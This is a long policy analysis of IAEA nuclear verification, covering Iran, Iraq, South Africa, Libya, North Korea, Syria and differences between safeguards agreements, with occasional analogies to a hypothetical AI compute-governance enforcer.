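The Institute for Science and International Security argued that the agency should have assessed all of Iran's nuclear weapons work in its May 2025 report, including about 15 other major sites described in the archive. The institute also objected to the agency's statement that the structured programme had ended in the early 2000s, because it believes that Iran continued the effort in a smaller and better disguised form.

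The Board had asked about undeclared nuclear material and the agency replied on that subject, which partly answers this criticism. But the institute also complains that the report did not describe the origins of the Fordow enrichment plant, which it says Iran began as part of the weapons programme to make weapon-grade uranium. The need for a link to nuclear material is a poor excuse for this omission, because enrichment is at the centre of the agency's work and a plant's original purpose helps the agency judge whether a state's account of its programme is complete.

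Iran made the opposite complaint. It said that the agency had a strictly technical mandate, was "not a judiciary body", and had no right to call a lawful activity, enrichment to 60%, a matter of concern. The agency itself accepted that this enrichment was not prohibited if done under safeguards. Iran is right that "serious concern" is a judgement rather than a measurement. But the report did not present enrichment to 60% as a violation, and inspectors have good reason to tell governments about a growing stock of material close to weapon grade.

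Other governments worried about precedent. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran promised not to do certain kinds of weapons work, but Russia insisted on a clause saying that the deal's provisions set no precedent for any other state. The agency's wider questions about weaponization in Iran thus remained an exception that governments did not write into the general rules.

### Did the link to nuclear material hold?

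The IAEA has investigated weapons work that uses no nuclear material, but its Board has still tied its verdicts to such material. Between 2005 and 2015 the agency studied Iranian missile designs, detonators and the layout of a possible test shaft, none of which required nuclear material. It relied partly on Iran's consent and partly on the Security Council's backing, and argued throughout that these activities might reveal undeclared uranium. The Board closed the case when the agency found weapons work but no diversion of nuclear material, and eventually declared a breach when the agency found unexplained uranium.

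At Marivan, IAEA inspectors had uranium particles to explain, and once Iran offered a possible explanation, the agency stopped pursuing the site as an outstanding issue. It would have had little reason to stop if it had wanted the uranium only as a pretext for reopening the warhead file. The evidence therefore does not support critics who would call the return to Marivan and Lavisan-Shian an evasion.

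The NPT forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to manufacture nuclear weapons, but Ford points out that the IAEA is not responsible for judging compliance with the treaty itself. Governments judge that for themselves, often from intelligence they do not publish. If a state does all its design work without nuclear material, no international inspector has a clear right to call that work a violation.

An AI enforcer whose mandate covered only large computing centres would face the same problem if it learned of dangerous research that used few chips. It could cite almost any sign of a forbidden purpose as a reason to look for hidden computers, much as the IAEA treated warhead designs as a reason to look for hidden uranium. In Iran, the IAEA needed outside permission to pursue such questions very far. An enforcer that could compel answers on its own authority would not need permission, so a narrow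 definition of a violation would limit its investigations much less.

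## What happened when the IAEA was given wider powers over one country?

Since 1991 the IAEA has worked in four countries with more authority than their safeguards agreements gave it. The UN Security Council imposed the extra powers on Iraq after a war, South Africa and Libya offered them, and Iran accepted them in a negotiated deal.

The powers in these cases may have stayed exceptional because each came from a separate grant of authority. On a broader reading, the agency learned methods in these countries that it later used everywhere.

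| Country | Who granted the extra powers | What they covered | How they ended | What entered the general system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–2007 | UN Security Council | Any place, person or document, destruction of equipment, and long-term monitoring of ordinary factories | Inspectors left in 1998 and 2003, and the Council closed the mandate in 2007 | Sampling practice and centrifuge expertise, but no powers |
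| South Africa, from 1993 | Its own government | Former weapons sites, records and staff | The agency stopped the extra monitoring in 2004 | The invited visit, as an informal practice |
| Libya, 2003–2004 | Its own government, under Western pressure | Bomb drawings, missile plants, explosives plants and universities | Libya lost interest once sanctions ended | No new power |
| Iran, 2016–2021 | Iran, in a deal that the Council endorsed | Centrifuge production, uranium concentrate and a ban on some weapons work | Iran stopped the extra monitoring in February 2021 | No new power |

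### Iraq: access to anything

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire, required Iraq to give up nuclear weapons and weapon-usable material, along with all components, research and factories that supported them. The inspectors' powers in Iraq therefore did not depend on a link to nuclear material, as they later did in Iran. The IAEA was to take custody of the weapon-usable material and to destroy, remove or "render harmless" the rest. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would do the same for chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles.

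The agency had to bargain for this role. In an interview in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, the safeguards official Dimitri Perricos recalls that Blix sent him to New York during the drafting to protect the agency's rights. He secured the nuclear work for the agency and a promise of UN transport. But the resolution gave UNSCOM the power to designate any sites that Iraq had not declared.

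Blix gave the work to an Action Team outside the Department of Safeguards, which answered only to him and the UN Security Council. Robert Kelley, an American nuclear weapons engineer and one of the team's deputy leaders, describes this arrangement in a study for a Swedish peace research institute (Kelley (2023), *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*). Iraq had no say over the inspectors' nationality, their equipment or how long they stayed. In August 1991 the Council's *Resolution 707 (1991)* also demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" and free use of aircraft. It ordered Iraq to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry.

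The usual limits on money and staff also no longer applied. Iraq paid for the inspections from its oil sales. Governments lent specialists the agency lacked, including British, German and Dutch centrifuge experts who searched for machines by serial number. When rumours spread that a dam near Mosul concealed nuclear construction, an American dam engineer joined the team and found nothing suspicious. Kelley estimates that inspectors spent about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995.

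This strength came largely from the US government. American intelligence identified the two Baghdad office buildings where inspectors seized the weapons programme's papers in September 1991, and about 90% of the raiding team was American. Iraqi officials took back the papers from the first building. The next day the inspectors refused to surrender those from the second, and Iraq held the team in a car park for several days before letting it leave with the documents. According to Kelley, the IAEA disliked losing control of the team so much that it later staffed the South African visits almost entirely with its own employees.

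Resolution 687 gave the IAEA 45 days to draw up a plan for destroying Iraq's nuclear programme and another 45 to carry it out. The inspectors feared that their mandate would soon end, so they destroyed centrifuges and other equipment before anyone had fully examined them. Iraqi officials later refused to answer some questions, saying that the inspectors should know what they had destroyed.

### From factory visits to one check a year

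In October 1991, *Security Council resolution 715 (1991)* approved plans for indefinite monitoring of Iraq. Iraq's ambassador warned other governments that they could be "next in line", according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand and Twelfth Meeting* (1991). He was mainly attacking UNSCOM's plan, but the IAEA's monitoring also reached far into civilian industry. Its inspectors lived in Iraq from August 1994 (IAEA, 1995), and a joint system tracked Iraq's imports of relevant goods (United Nations, 1995). By 1998 the team had carried out about 1,500 visits and interviews, mostly in places such as machine-tool factories and chemical plants.

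There the inspectors listed machine tools, recorded their serial numbers and came back to check them. Kelley sees this as the agency's normal culture of listing declared objects and repeatedly verifying them. Although the inspectors had nearly unlimited access, they still worked much as they would have with drums of uranium.

The inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998. Kelley writes that Iraq threw them out after American bombing. But the IAEA told the Council in a January 2003 report that it had withdrawn them because military action was imminent and UNSCOM, which supplied their transport, was leaving. The agency's account is more credible, since it made the decision.

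For the next four years inspectors visited once a year, under the ordinary safeguards agreement, to check several tons of natural and low-enriched uranium under seal. The Council had not repealed any of its resolutions, so the agency still had the legal right to go anywhere in Iraq. In practice only the yearly checks continued, probably because they were a small burden on Iraq.

Inspectors regained wider access when Iraq faced a new war. They resumed work on 27 November 2002 under another Council resolution, 1441, and within two months had carried out 139 inspections at 106 sites, including two presidential sites. They left again in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, but their mandate formally continued. The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) records that the Council ended it on 29 June 2007. The Council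 kept none of the special powers but urged Iraq to adopt an Additional Protocol, which Iraq later did.

### South Africa and Libya: powers by invitation

Before 1991 South Africa was outside the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited only three places there. It then joined the treaty and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium, but did not have to explain where it came from. In 1993 the government announced that it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them, and invited the agency to check.

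South Africa's invitation covered every site linked to the weapons programme, and other places case by case. It excluded questions about military delivery systems and about foreign suppliers, who might have been prosecuted because of the answers. Kelley, then the only agency employee cleared to handle weapons information, investigated the weapons in about 30 person-days, while colleagues spent hundreds more on the enrichment records. He found South Africa's account true as far as anyone could determine, but the country had already destroyed most of the records and weapon parts, which limited what he could check.

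The IAEA went on monitoring some of the machine tools and presses from South Africa's nuclear weapons programme until 2004. It stopped because the safeguards agreement did not require the work and the inspectors were needed elsewhere. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium, which any state may do if it accepts safeguards on the material.

In October 2003 Britain and others intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, and in December Libya revealed that it had drawings for a nuclear bomb, supplied from Pakistan. Libya had broken its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear material, but possessing the drawings was not a breach. It opened about 20 sites to inspectors anyway, hoping to end sanctions and avoid being invaded as Iraq had been.

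Two weapons engineers, Kelley and a French colleague, had one day with the drawings. The agency had no secure place to keep the drawings, so it sent them to Britain and the United States. The engineers worked out what equipment the design would require and looked for it. In Libya's missile factories, they found vacuum furnaces that could be adapted to melt enough uranium for a weapon.

The agency briefly listed these factories for continuing inspection, then removed them because they did not process nuclear material. Kelley calls this a unilateral surrender of valuable knowledge. He is right that the furnaces mattered, but the ordinary agreement gave inspectors no routine right to visit a missile factory. Inspectors would have needed Libya's continued consent, and Libya stopped cooperating soon after the sanctions against it ended.

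### The 2015 deal with Iran

Iran's extra obligations came from the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which it concluded in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its limits took effect in January 2016. Iran could enrich uranium only at Natanz, with no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. It could stockpile no more than 202.8 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%, according to the Congressional Research Service. That amount contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, or a tenth of the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium.

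Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and the early-notice rule for new plants. The agency installed enrichment monitors, electronic seals and cameras. Some of the cameras were in workshops that made centrifuge parts, which ordinary inspections do not cover. The agency was to monitor rotor tubes and bellows, the main moving parts of a centrifuge, for 20 years and uranium concentrate for 25.

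In Section T of the deal's first annex, which covered weaponization, Iran promised not to simulate nuclear explosive devices on computers or develop neutron sources driven by explosives. Iran could use multi-point detonation systems and certain high-speed cameras only for non-nuclear purposes, with the approval of a commission of the deal's members and under monitoring.

Few texts have defined forbidden weapons work as clearly as Section T, but it neither required Iran to declare its relevant equipment nor set out how inspectors would check compliance. In 2017 Amano said that the agency's tools for this section were limited. Russia maintained that checking it was not the agency's job. Russia's argument was the weaker one, since the Security Council had asked the agency to verify all of Iran's "nuclear-related commitments" under the deal. Even so, a mandate to verify a ban is of little use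 if the country does not have to declare anything or let inspectors into its laboratories.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in July 2019. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring, which had been planned for 20 years and had worked fully for five. The cameras kept recording under a temporary arrangement, but the agency could see the footage only if Iran returned to the deal. In June 2022, after the Board passed a resolution criticising it, Iran had the agency remove all the equipment installed for the deal. A partial agreement in 2023 put cameras back in some centrifuge workshops, but in June 2026 Grossi reported that the agency could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

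The deal also contained a mechanism, called snapback, for restoring older UN sanctions. If a member complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, which any permanent member could veto. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback in August 2025. On 27 September the Council's resolutions of 2006 to 2010 came back into force. They order Iran to suspend enrichment, ratify the Protocol and cooperate with the agency on its wider questions. Iran, China and Russia deny that the step was valid.

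The return of sanctions broadened the agency's formal mandate but probably reduced its access. Earlier that September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister had agreed on procedures for inspections, including at the sites bombed in June. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board demanded compliance with the restored resolutions, and blamed the European governments' use of snapback. New American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 then halted most of the remaining inspections, so the return of sanctions explains only part of the lost access. Murphy reported that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the Board met in November 2026. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reported that Iran had told the agency it would not discuss resuming inspections while under military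 threat.

### Powers stayed behind, but some methods travelled

The first reading is right about powers. Only Iraq had to accept the Action Team's right to enter any building or destroy equipment, and the Iran deal expressly set no precedent. But the separate grants do not explain when access ended. Twice in Iraq, the legal mandate stayed in force for four years after inspectors had left. Iraq let inspectors in because it had lost a war in 1991 and was threatened with another in 2002.

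The second reading holds for some techniques. In 1991 the agency had no centrifuge experts of its own, but by 2003 it had gained enough experience in Iraq to send its own team to Libya. Invited visits also spread, because they need no new law. In February 2004, for example, Kelley and another inspector went quietly to Syria to settle an American accusation that the agency was helping Syria develop nuclear facilities.

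Environmental sampling is a more complicated case, because intelligence services had already used it for decades and the IAEA mainly learned in Iraq how to do it properly. Early on, inspectors collected soil, which was nearly useless because soil naturally contains uranium. Some samples were contaminated at the IAEA and led to false accusations against Iraq. The agency responded with strict procedures for clean sampling, which it now uses generally.

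These techniques spread where ordinary agreements already allowed them, as they allowed surface sampling. In 1998 inspectors were running four air samplers in Iraq as part of a wide-area search, a method that needs the Board's approval elsewhere. They also tracked Iraq's flow-forming machines, dual-use equipment that governments left out of the Additional Protocol. The agency did not notice a Malaysian company making centrifuge parts for Libya, because the company's factory held no nuclear material.

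The agency also lost some of what it had learned. Its field files on South Africa went missing in the late 1990s, and when some of them turned up in 2008, staff shredded them. An automated AI enforcer would be unlikely to lose knowledge this way, and it could apply a technique learned in one country to every other country at once. Legal limits on where it could use that technique would therefore matter more than they did for the IAEA, whose methods spread slowly even where the law allowed them.

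## What can the IAEA do when a state refuses access?

The IAEA has no police and cannot force entry. When a state refuses access, the agency can ask again, report the refusal to the Board of Governors and cut off some assistance. Only governments can take stronger measures. The agency's ordinary work therefore depends on the consent of the state it inspects, which the state can withhold at several points.

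| Stage | What the state can do | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the NPT | Stay out, as India, Israel and Pakistan have | Inspect only what the state offers |
| Concluding a safeguards agreement | Delay, although the treaty allows 18 months for negotiations | Report that it can draw no conclusion |
| Accepting named inspectors | Object to any individual, even after accepting them | Propose others, and take repeated refusals to the Board |
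| Issuing visas | Take its time | Complain, or rely on the Additional Protocol, which sets a one-month limit |
| Admitting a special inspection | Deny that the agency needs the extra access | Seek arbitration or an urgent call from the Board |
| Staying in the NPT | Leave on three months' notice | Very little, because the comprehensive safeguards agreement ends too |

A state's right to reject inspectors can weaken inspections, though governments have good reasons to want it, for example to keep out citizens of a country they are at war with. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced enrichment inspectors, as its agreement allowed. The agency lost people who had spent years learning how Iran's centrifuge plants worked.

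Article X of the NPT lets a party leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Other governments may still hold it responsible for earlier breaches, but inspectors can no longer go in to collect the evidence.

### From a request to the Security Council

If inspectors want to see a building that a state has not declared, the agency may seek a special inspection under paragraph 73 of INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 77 requires the two sides to consult at once, but the agency gets the extra access only "in agreement with the State". If they cannot agree, either side can ask for arbitration, which may be slow.

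If the Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent" for verification, paragraph 18 lets it call on the state to take it without delay, even while arbitration is under way. A state that still refuses risks a formal finding against it.

The Board can take a case to the Security Council on two grounds. Under Article XII.C of the Statute, it can find the state in non-compliance. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, it need only find that the agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. Without this lower standard, a state could avoid referral by hiding the evidence well. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The IAEA recounts that in June 2025 the Board made both findings against Iran and called action by Iran "essential and urgent". The Board did not refer the case to the Security Council at that point.

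Governments have never agreed on what non-compliance means. According to Alvira's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, the term appears in neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements. The agency's glossary, which has no legal status, defines it as a violation of a safeguards agreement but doesn't specify how serious the violation must be. Alvira presumes that the Board wanted flexibility to handle unusual cases.

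The Board has used this discretion unevenly. In 1992 it reported Romania to the Security Council, for information only, over a small amount of plutonium that the previous regime had separated. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, and the Board expressed concern but made no finding. Both governments had cooperated, and neither quantity was close to enough for a bomb. This flexibility keeps small breaches from becoming crises, but it also gives some weight to Iran's complaint of double standards.

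### North Korea: a lie that chemistry exposed

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. The next month it declared it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. It said it had done this only once, in 1990, using damaged fuel rods.

Inspectors could check this because plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. Samples from the plant indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also did not match the declared product, so there had to be more plutonium somewhere.

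The agency could not tell whether North Korea had hidden grams or kilograms of plutonium. American intelligence thought the country might have enough for one or two bombs. Satellite images showed two places near the plant that looked like waste stores, which North Korea had apparently tried to disguise. Samples of that waste could have shown how much plutonium the plant had produced.

On 9 February 1993 Blix asked for a special inspection of both places. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to nuclear work, and objected to the agency's use of information from the United States, its enemy. On 25 February the Board called the access "essential and urgent". On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, blaming the agency's bias and a large American and South Korean military exercise.

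On 1 April the Board found, by 28 votes to 2, that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States.

Inspectors remained in the country, but North Korea decided what they could do. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting the agency set aside the ones it wanted to measure. Those measurements could have shown whether this was the reactor's original fuel or whether North Korea had replaced an earlier load and extracted its plutonium. Workers mixed up the rods, which destroyed that evidence. The Board suspended most technical assistance in June, and North Korea responded by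 leaving the IAEA, though not the NPT.

The American government considered bombing Yongbyon but made a deal in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze. The deal postponed the disputed inspection until the reactor project was well advanced. The project never got that far, so inspectors never saw the two waste sites.

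The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. In December North Korea broke the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, claiming that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The Board reported the case to the Security Council again, but the Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 under another deal, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009.

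Inspectors in North Korea contradicted its declaration within months, using methods the agency had hardly tried before Iraq. The failure was in the response rather than in detection. American diplomacy achieved eight valuable years without new plutonium from Yongbyon, partly by agreeing to postpone the inspection that the agency had asked for.

### Syria: a power the agency chose not to use

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in Syria's eastern desert. The United States said the following April that the building had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. ElBaradei complained that Israel had bombed first and that the agency had received the information far too late to check it.

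Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli missiles. Syria then refused further access to the site and to three other places that might have been connected with it.

Several Western experts and officials urged the agency to demand a special inspection. It never did, probably because it expected a refusal. It had carried out only one such inspection, in Romania, at the government's own request. Its only demand for one against a government's wishes, in North Korea, had ended with that country announcing its withdrawal. A second refusal would have further weakened the agency's power to demand special inspections, and there was little left to see at the main site.

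In May 2011 Amano reported, without a special inspection, that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Security Council took no action. Amano's decision to forgo the inspection was defensible, since it would probably have produced the same result more slowly. But it left the power unused in the kind of case it exists for, and the next government that wants to refuse access has less reason to fear it.

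### Iran since June 2025

The agency itself stopped work in Iran when the Israeli attacks began on 13 June 2025. The IAEA (2025) reported that it did so for safety reasons and with Iran's agreement, and that by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rauf (2025), who formerly led the agency's work on verification and security policy, explains in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that the law lets Iran's Supreme National Security Council withhold inspections until it is satisfied about security. Iran maintained that the law merely made the council responsible for deciding each request.

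Some access continued. Inspectors went to the Bushehr power plant in August 2025 to verify refuelling, which Russia had insisted on under its own nuclear agreement with Iran. By February 2026 Iran had also admitted inspectors to its undamaged facilities, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, but it kept them out of the bombed ones. Grossi had signed an agreement on inspections in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled it without taking any steps to carry it out, as Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports.

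Inspectors had never visited the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's finding. They planned to see it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. In February 2026 the IAEA asked again for access and offered to start with the design documents, at an office in Tehran if necessary. It also asked to check a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, because satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance. Iran replied only that both places had come under illegal attack.

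Diplomats believe the plant is inside the same tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the agency does not know whether it is. If the diplomats are right, Iran may have uranium close to weapon grade next to a plant designed to enrich it further, though nobody outside Iran knows whether that plant works. The uranium is also easy to move. Rauf writes that Iran's stock at 60% could fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm across.

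The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of US-Iranian talks that Grossi had attended. The agency stopped its inspections for a second time. It returned on 1–3 June to Bushehr, which accounts for only three of Iran's 22 declared facilities. It had no access to the other 19 and no information about their condition.

In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi said that inspectors would get into the enrichment sites under its terms, according to Pandey's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026), but they did not. In August Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, demanded a new protocol for wartime inspections before anyone entered the damaged facilities, according to Iranian state broadcaster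 Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). The UK government told the Board in September that Iran had prevented all field inspections during the latest reporting period. Inspectors then spent four days at Bushehr.

In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant and could return to Iran at short notice. It suggested "technical and gradual measures", the Associated Press reported. The Board met the following week, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to admit inspectors. On 7 December, Eslami said that there were still no inspectors in Iran and that its Leader had not authorised talks (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

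Iran has not left the NPT, but members of its parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). A government spokesman said in November that Iran would honour the treaty as long as it remained a party, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). His statement is legally correct, but it can also be read as a warning that Iran might withdraw.

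### Can inspections go ahead under threat of attack?

Iran told the agency in February 2026 that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It argues that its agreement has no provisions for wartime, that the United States and Israel are still threatening its nuclear sites, and that inspections could help them choose targets. The United States sits on the agency's Board and would learn what inspectors found. It has also offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, as Iran noted in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

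The four Western governments reply that inspectors are ready and that, according to Grossi, no technical obstacle keeps them out. The agency adds that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

Physical danger explains only part of Iran's position. Rauf lists unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds among the hazards at the damaged sites, and the agency twice stopped its own work because of attacks. But Iran admitted inspectors to Bushehr in June 2026, even after reporting attacks on that site in March and April, one of which damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. It also refused to show design documents in an office in Tehran.

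The fear of helping an attacker is more serious. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi leadership. UNSCOM was separate from the IAEA, but Iran has reason to remember the case. If Iran told the agency where the Isfahan plant was, it might well be giving its enemies a target. The Western reply does not address this fear, because a site can be technically accessible and still be in danger of attack once its location is known.

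Even so, Iran's argument supports a narrower refusal than the one Iran has made. It could justify delaying visits to the most sensitive places or limiting who sees the exact locations, but not withholding every report on the damaged facilities. The agreement requires those reports "without delay", and Iran promised them again in Cairo. The argument also does not explain why Iran closed undamaged research reactors that the agency had known about for years. If a threat of attack could suspend safeguards indefinitely, any state with a powerful enemy could stop inspections just when its reasons for wanting a bomb were strongest. North Korea used much the same argument in 1993.

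### What consent prevents and what it costs

Requiring consent protects states from inspectors who overreach. They cannot search a ministry on a hunch, and a powerful member cannot use them to enter a rival's military bases at will. Many governments would probably not have accepted inspectors without this protection.

When a state refuses access, inspectors see least where they most need to look. In Iran, they can check the Russian fuel at Bushehr, which is enriched to 4.5% and of little use for a bomb, but not the uranium at Isfahan, which is enriched to 60%. Other governments can learn something from a refusal, but not whether the state is hiding a weapons programme or trying to protect its nuclear sites from bombing.

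An AI enforcer that could shut down a computing centre remotely would not have this weakness, but the state would lose its main defence against a mistaken or abusive inspection. Governments would need to replace that defence, for example with a court that had to approve each forced entry.

The IAEA has never had such power. Israel bombed the building in Syria, and Israel and the United States bombed the plants in Iran, without authority from the agency. On the first day of the 2025 attacks, Grossi reminded the Board that the General Conference had called armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law. The attacks also made the inspectors' work harder, by destroying evidence in Syria and causing them to lose track of the uranium in Iran. Yet Alvira points to reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the Board's finding and used the finding to justify war.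 The agency had no power to force its way into Iran's plants or to stop governments from using its findings to justify attacks.

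## Why are some states inspected much less than others?

Israel and the United States, which bombed Iran's nuclear plants, accept much less inspection than Iran agreed to. Iran has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, while Israel has accepted safeguards on only one research reactor, and the United States lets the IAEA choose which facilities to inspect from a list that the US government drew up. Iran has urged the agency's members to "reject double standards", according to IMNA's *Iran Condemns US, Israeli Attacks on Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards*.

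The table combines the conclusions of the IAEA's latest yearly statement, which covers 2025, with the fuller account of the agency's checks in its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024). The 2025 conclusions come from a summary by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026).

| Type of agreement | States | What the agency looks for | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
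| Comprehensive, with an Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | Diversion of declared material, misuse of declared plants, and undeclared material or activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, with a Protocol, evaluation unfinished | 63 | The same | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, without a Protocol | 32 | The same, but with fewer tools for finding undeclared activities | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
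| Iran (comprehensive, without a Protocol) | 1 | The same, where it has access | Declared material at undamaged facilities remained in peaceful activities; no conclusion for some of the bombed ones |
| Comprehensive, with an old small quantities protocol | 11 | Very little, because most of its rights are suspended | None |
| Item-specific (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Diversion of listed material, or misuse of listed plants and items | The listed items remained in peaceful activities |
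| Voluntary offer (the five nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Unreported withdrawal of material from selected facilities | The material remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
| None, although the NPT requires one | 3 | Nothing | None |

The table excludes North Korea, which expelled IAEA inspectors in 2009. The European Union noted that Guinea and Somalia brought safeguards agreements into force in 2026, so only Equatorial Guinea remains in the last row.

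### What the conclusions cover

In its statement for 2023, the IAEA concluded that Syria's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. The same document repeated that the building Israel destroyed in 2007 was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The two statements are consistent because a conclusion about declared material does not cover a secret reactor. It would therefore be a serious mistake to treat the conclusion as evidence that Syria had declared everything it should have.

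In a country without a Protocol, analysts still look for signs of undeclared work and would report any they found. But the agency says it cannot give "credible assurance" that there is none without the access and information the Protocol provides. Even its strongest conclusion, for the 75 states, is an inference from a wide search that found nothing.

The agency can also give a state a weaker conclusion without accusing it of anything. Ukraine has a Protocol, but the agency could not draw the strongest conclusion about it for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of its material. The European Union noted that the agency had found nothing there to raise a proliferation concern.

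### Countries with almost nothing to inspect

More than half the states with comprehensive agreements have little or no nuclear material. Since the 1970s such states have been able to sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the inspection procedures. In June 2025, 99 states had one in operation, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

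The original text, from 1974, suspended so many safeguards requirements that the agency could not check whether a state still qualified. A state qualified if it had no nuclear material in a facility and its total holdings were below set limits, such as ten tonnes of natural uranium. But it did not have to send the agency a first inventory, and inspectors had no right to visit.

In 2005 the Board called this a weakness and approved a new text. Under the new text, states that have or plan a nuclear facility cannot use the protocol, and the others must send an inventory and accept some inspections. But the Board could not impose the change, because each state had to agree to it in an exchange of letters. At the end of 2023, 21 states still had the old version, including Saudi Arabia, which was building its first research reactor.

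Until then the agency had given these states the same conclusion about declared material as their neighbours, although it had no right to check. In its statement for 2023 it said it would stop. The number of old protocols fell by only one in 2023, but six states, including Saudi Arabia, amended or gave up theirs in 2024. The agency's decision to stop giving the conclusion probably helped, and it required no new legal power.

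### Ten facilities in five countries

The NPT does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept any safeguards. The United States offered to accept some in 1967, when West Germany, Japan and others feared that inspections would burden only their own nuclear industries. The other four eventually made offers too.

In 2023 the agency applied safeguards at ten of the facilities the five had listed, and Japan's atomic energy research agency, JAEA, gives the same number for 2024. The IAEA says its inspectors worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide that year, so the ten made up less than 1% of the total.

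The NPT allows nuclear-weapon states to make bombs, so inspections there aren't meant to catch them doing so. The agency chooses which facilities to inspect largely for reasons that have little to do with the host country. Another agreement may require safeguards at a particular plant, or inspectors may want to try out new equipment there. It can also be cheaper to check nuclear fuel before a nuclear-weapon state exports it than after it reaches a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

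The host may also withdraw material from safeguards if it follows the agreement. The IAEA reported no such withdrawals from the selected facilities in France, Russia and the United Kingdom in 2023, which implies there were some in China or the United States.

### India's civilian list

Item-specific agreements usually began when a foreign supplier sold a reactor or fuel on condition that inspectors could check how the buyer used it. Pakistan has ten such agreements. At the end of 2022 they covered seven power reactors and two research reactors, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website. India had eleven power reactors, three fuel fabrication plants and two stores under safeguards. Israel has one reactor under safeguards, but they do not cover its reactor at Dimona, where outside experts believe it made plutonium for weapons.

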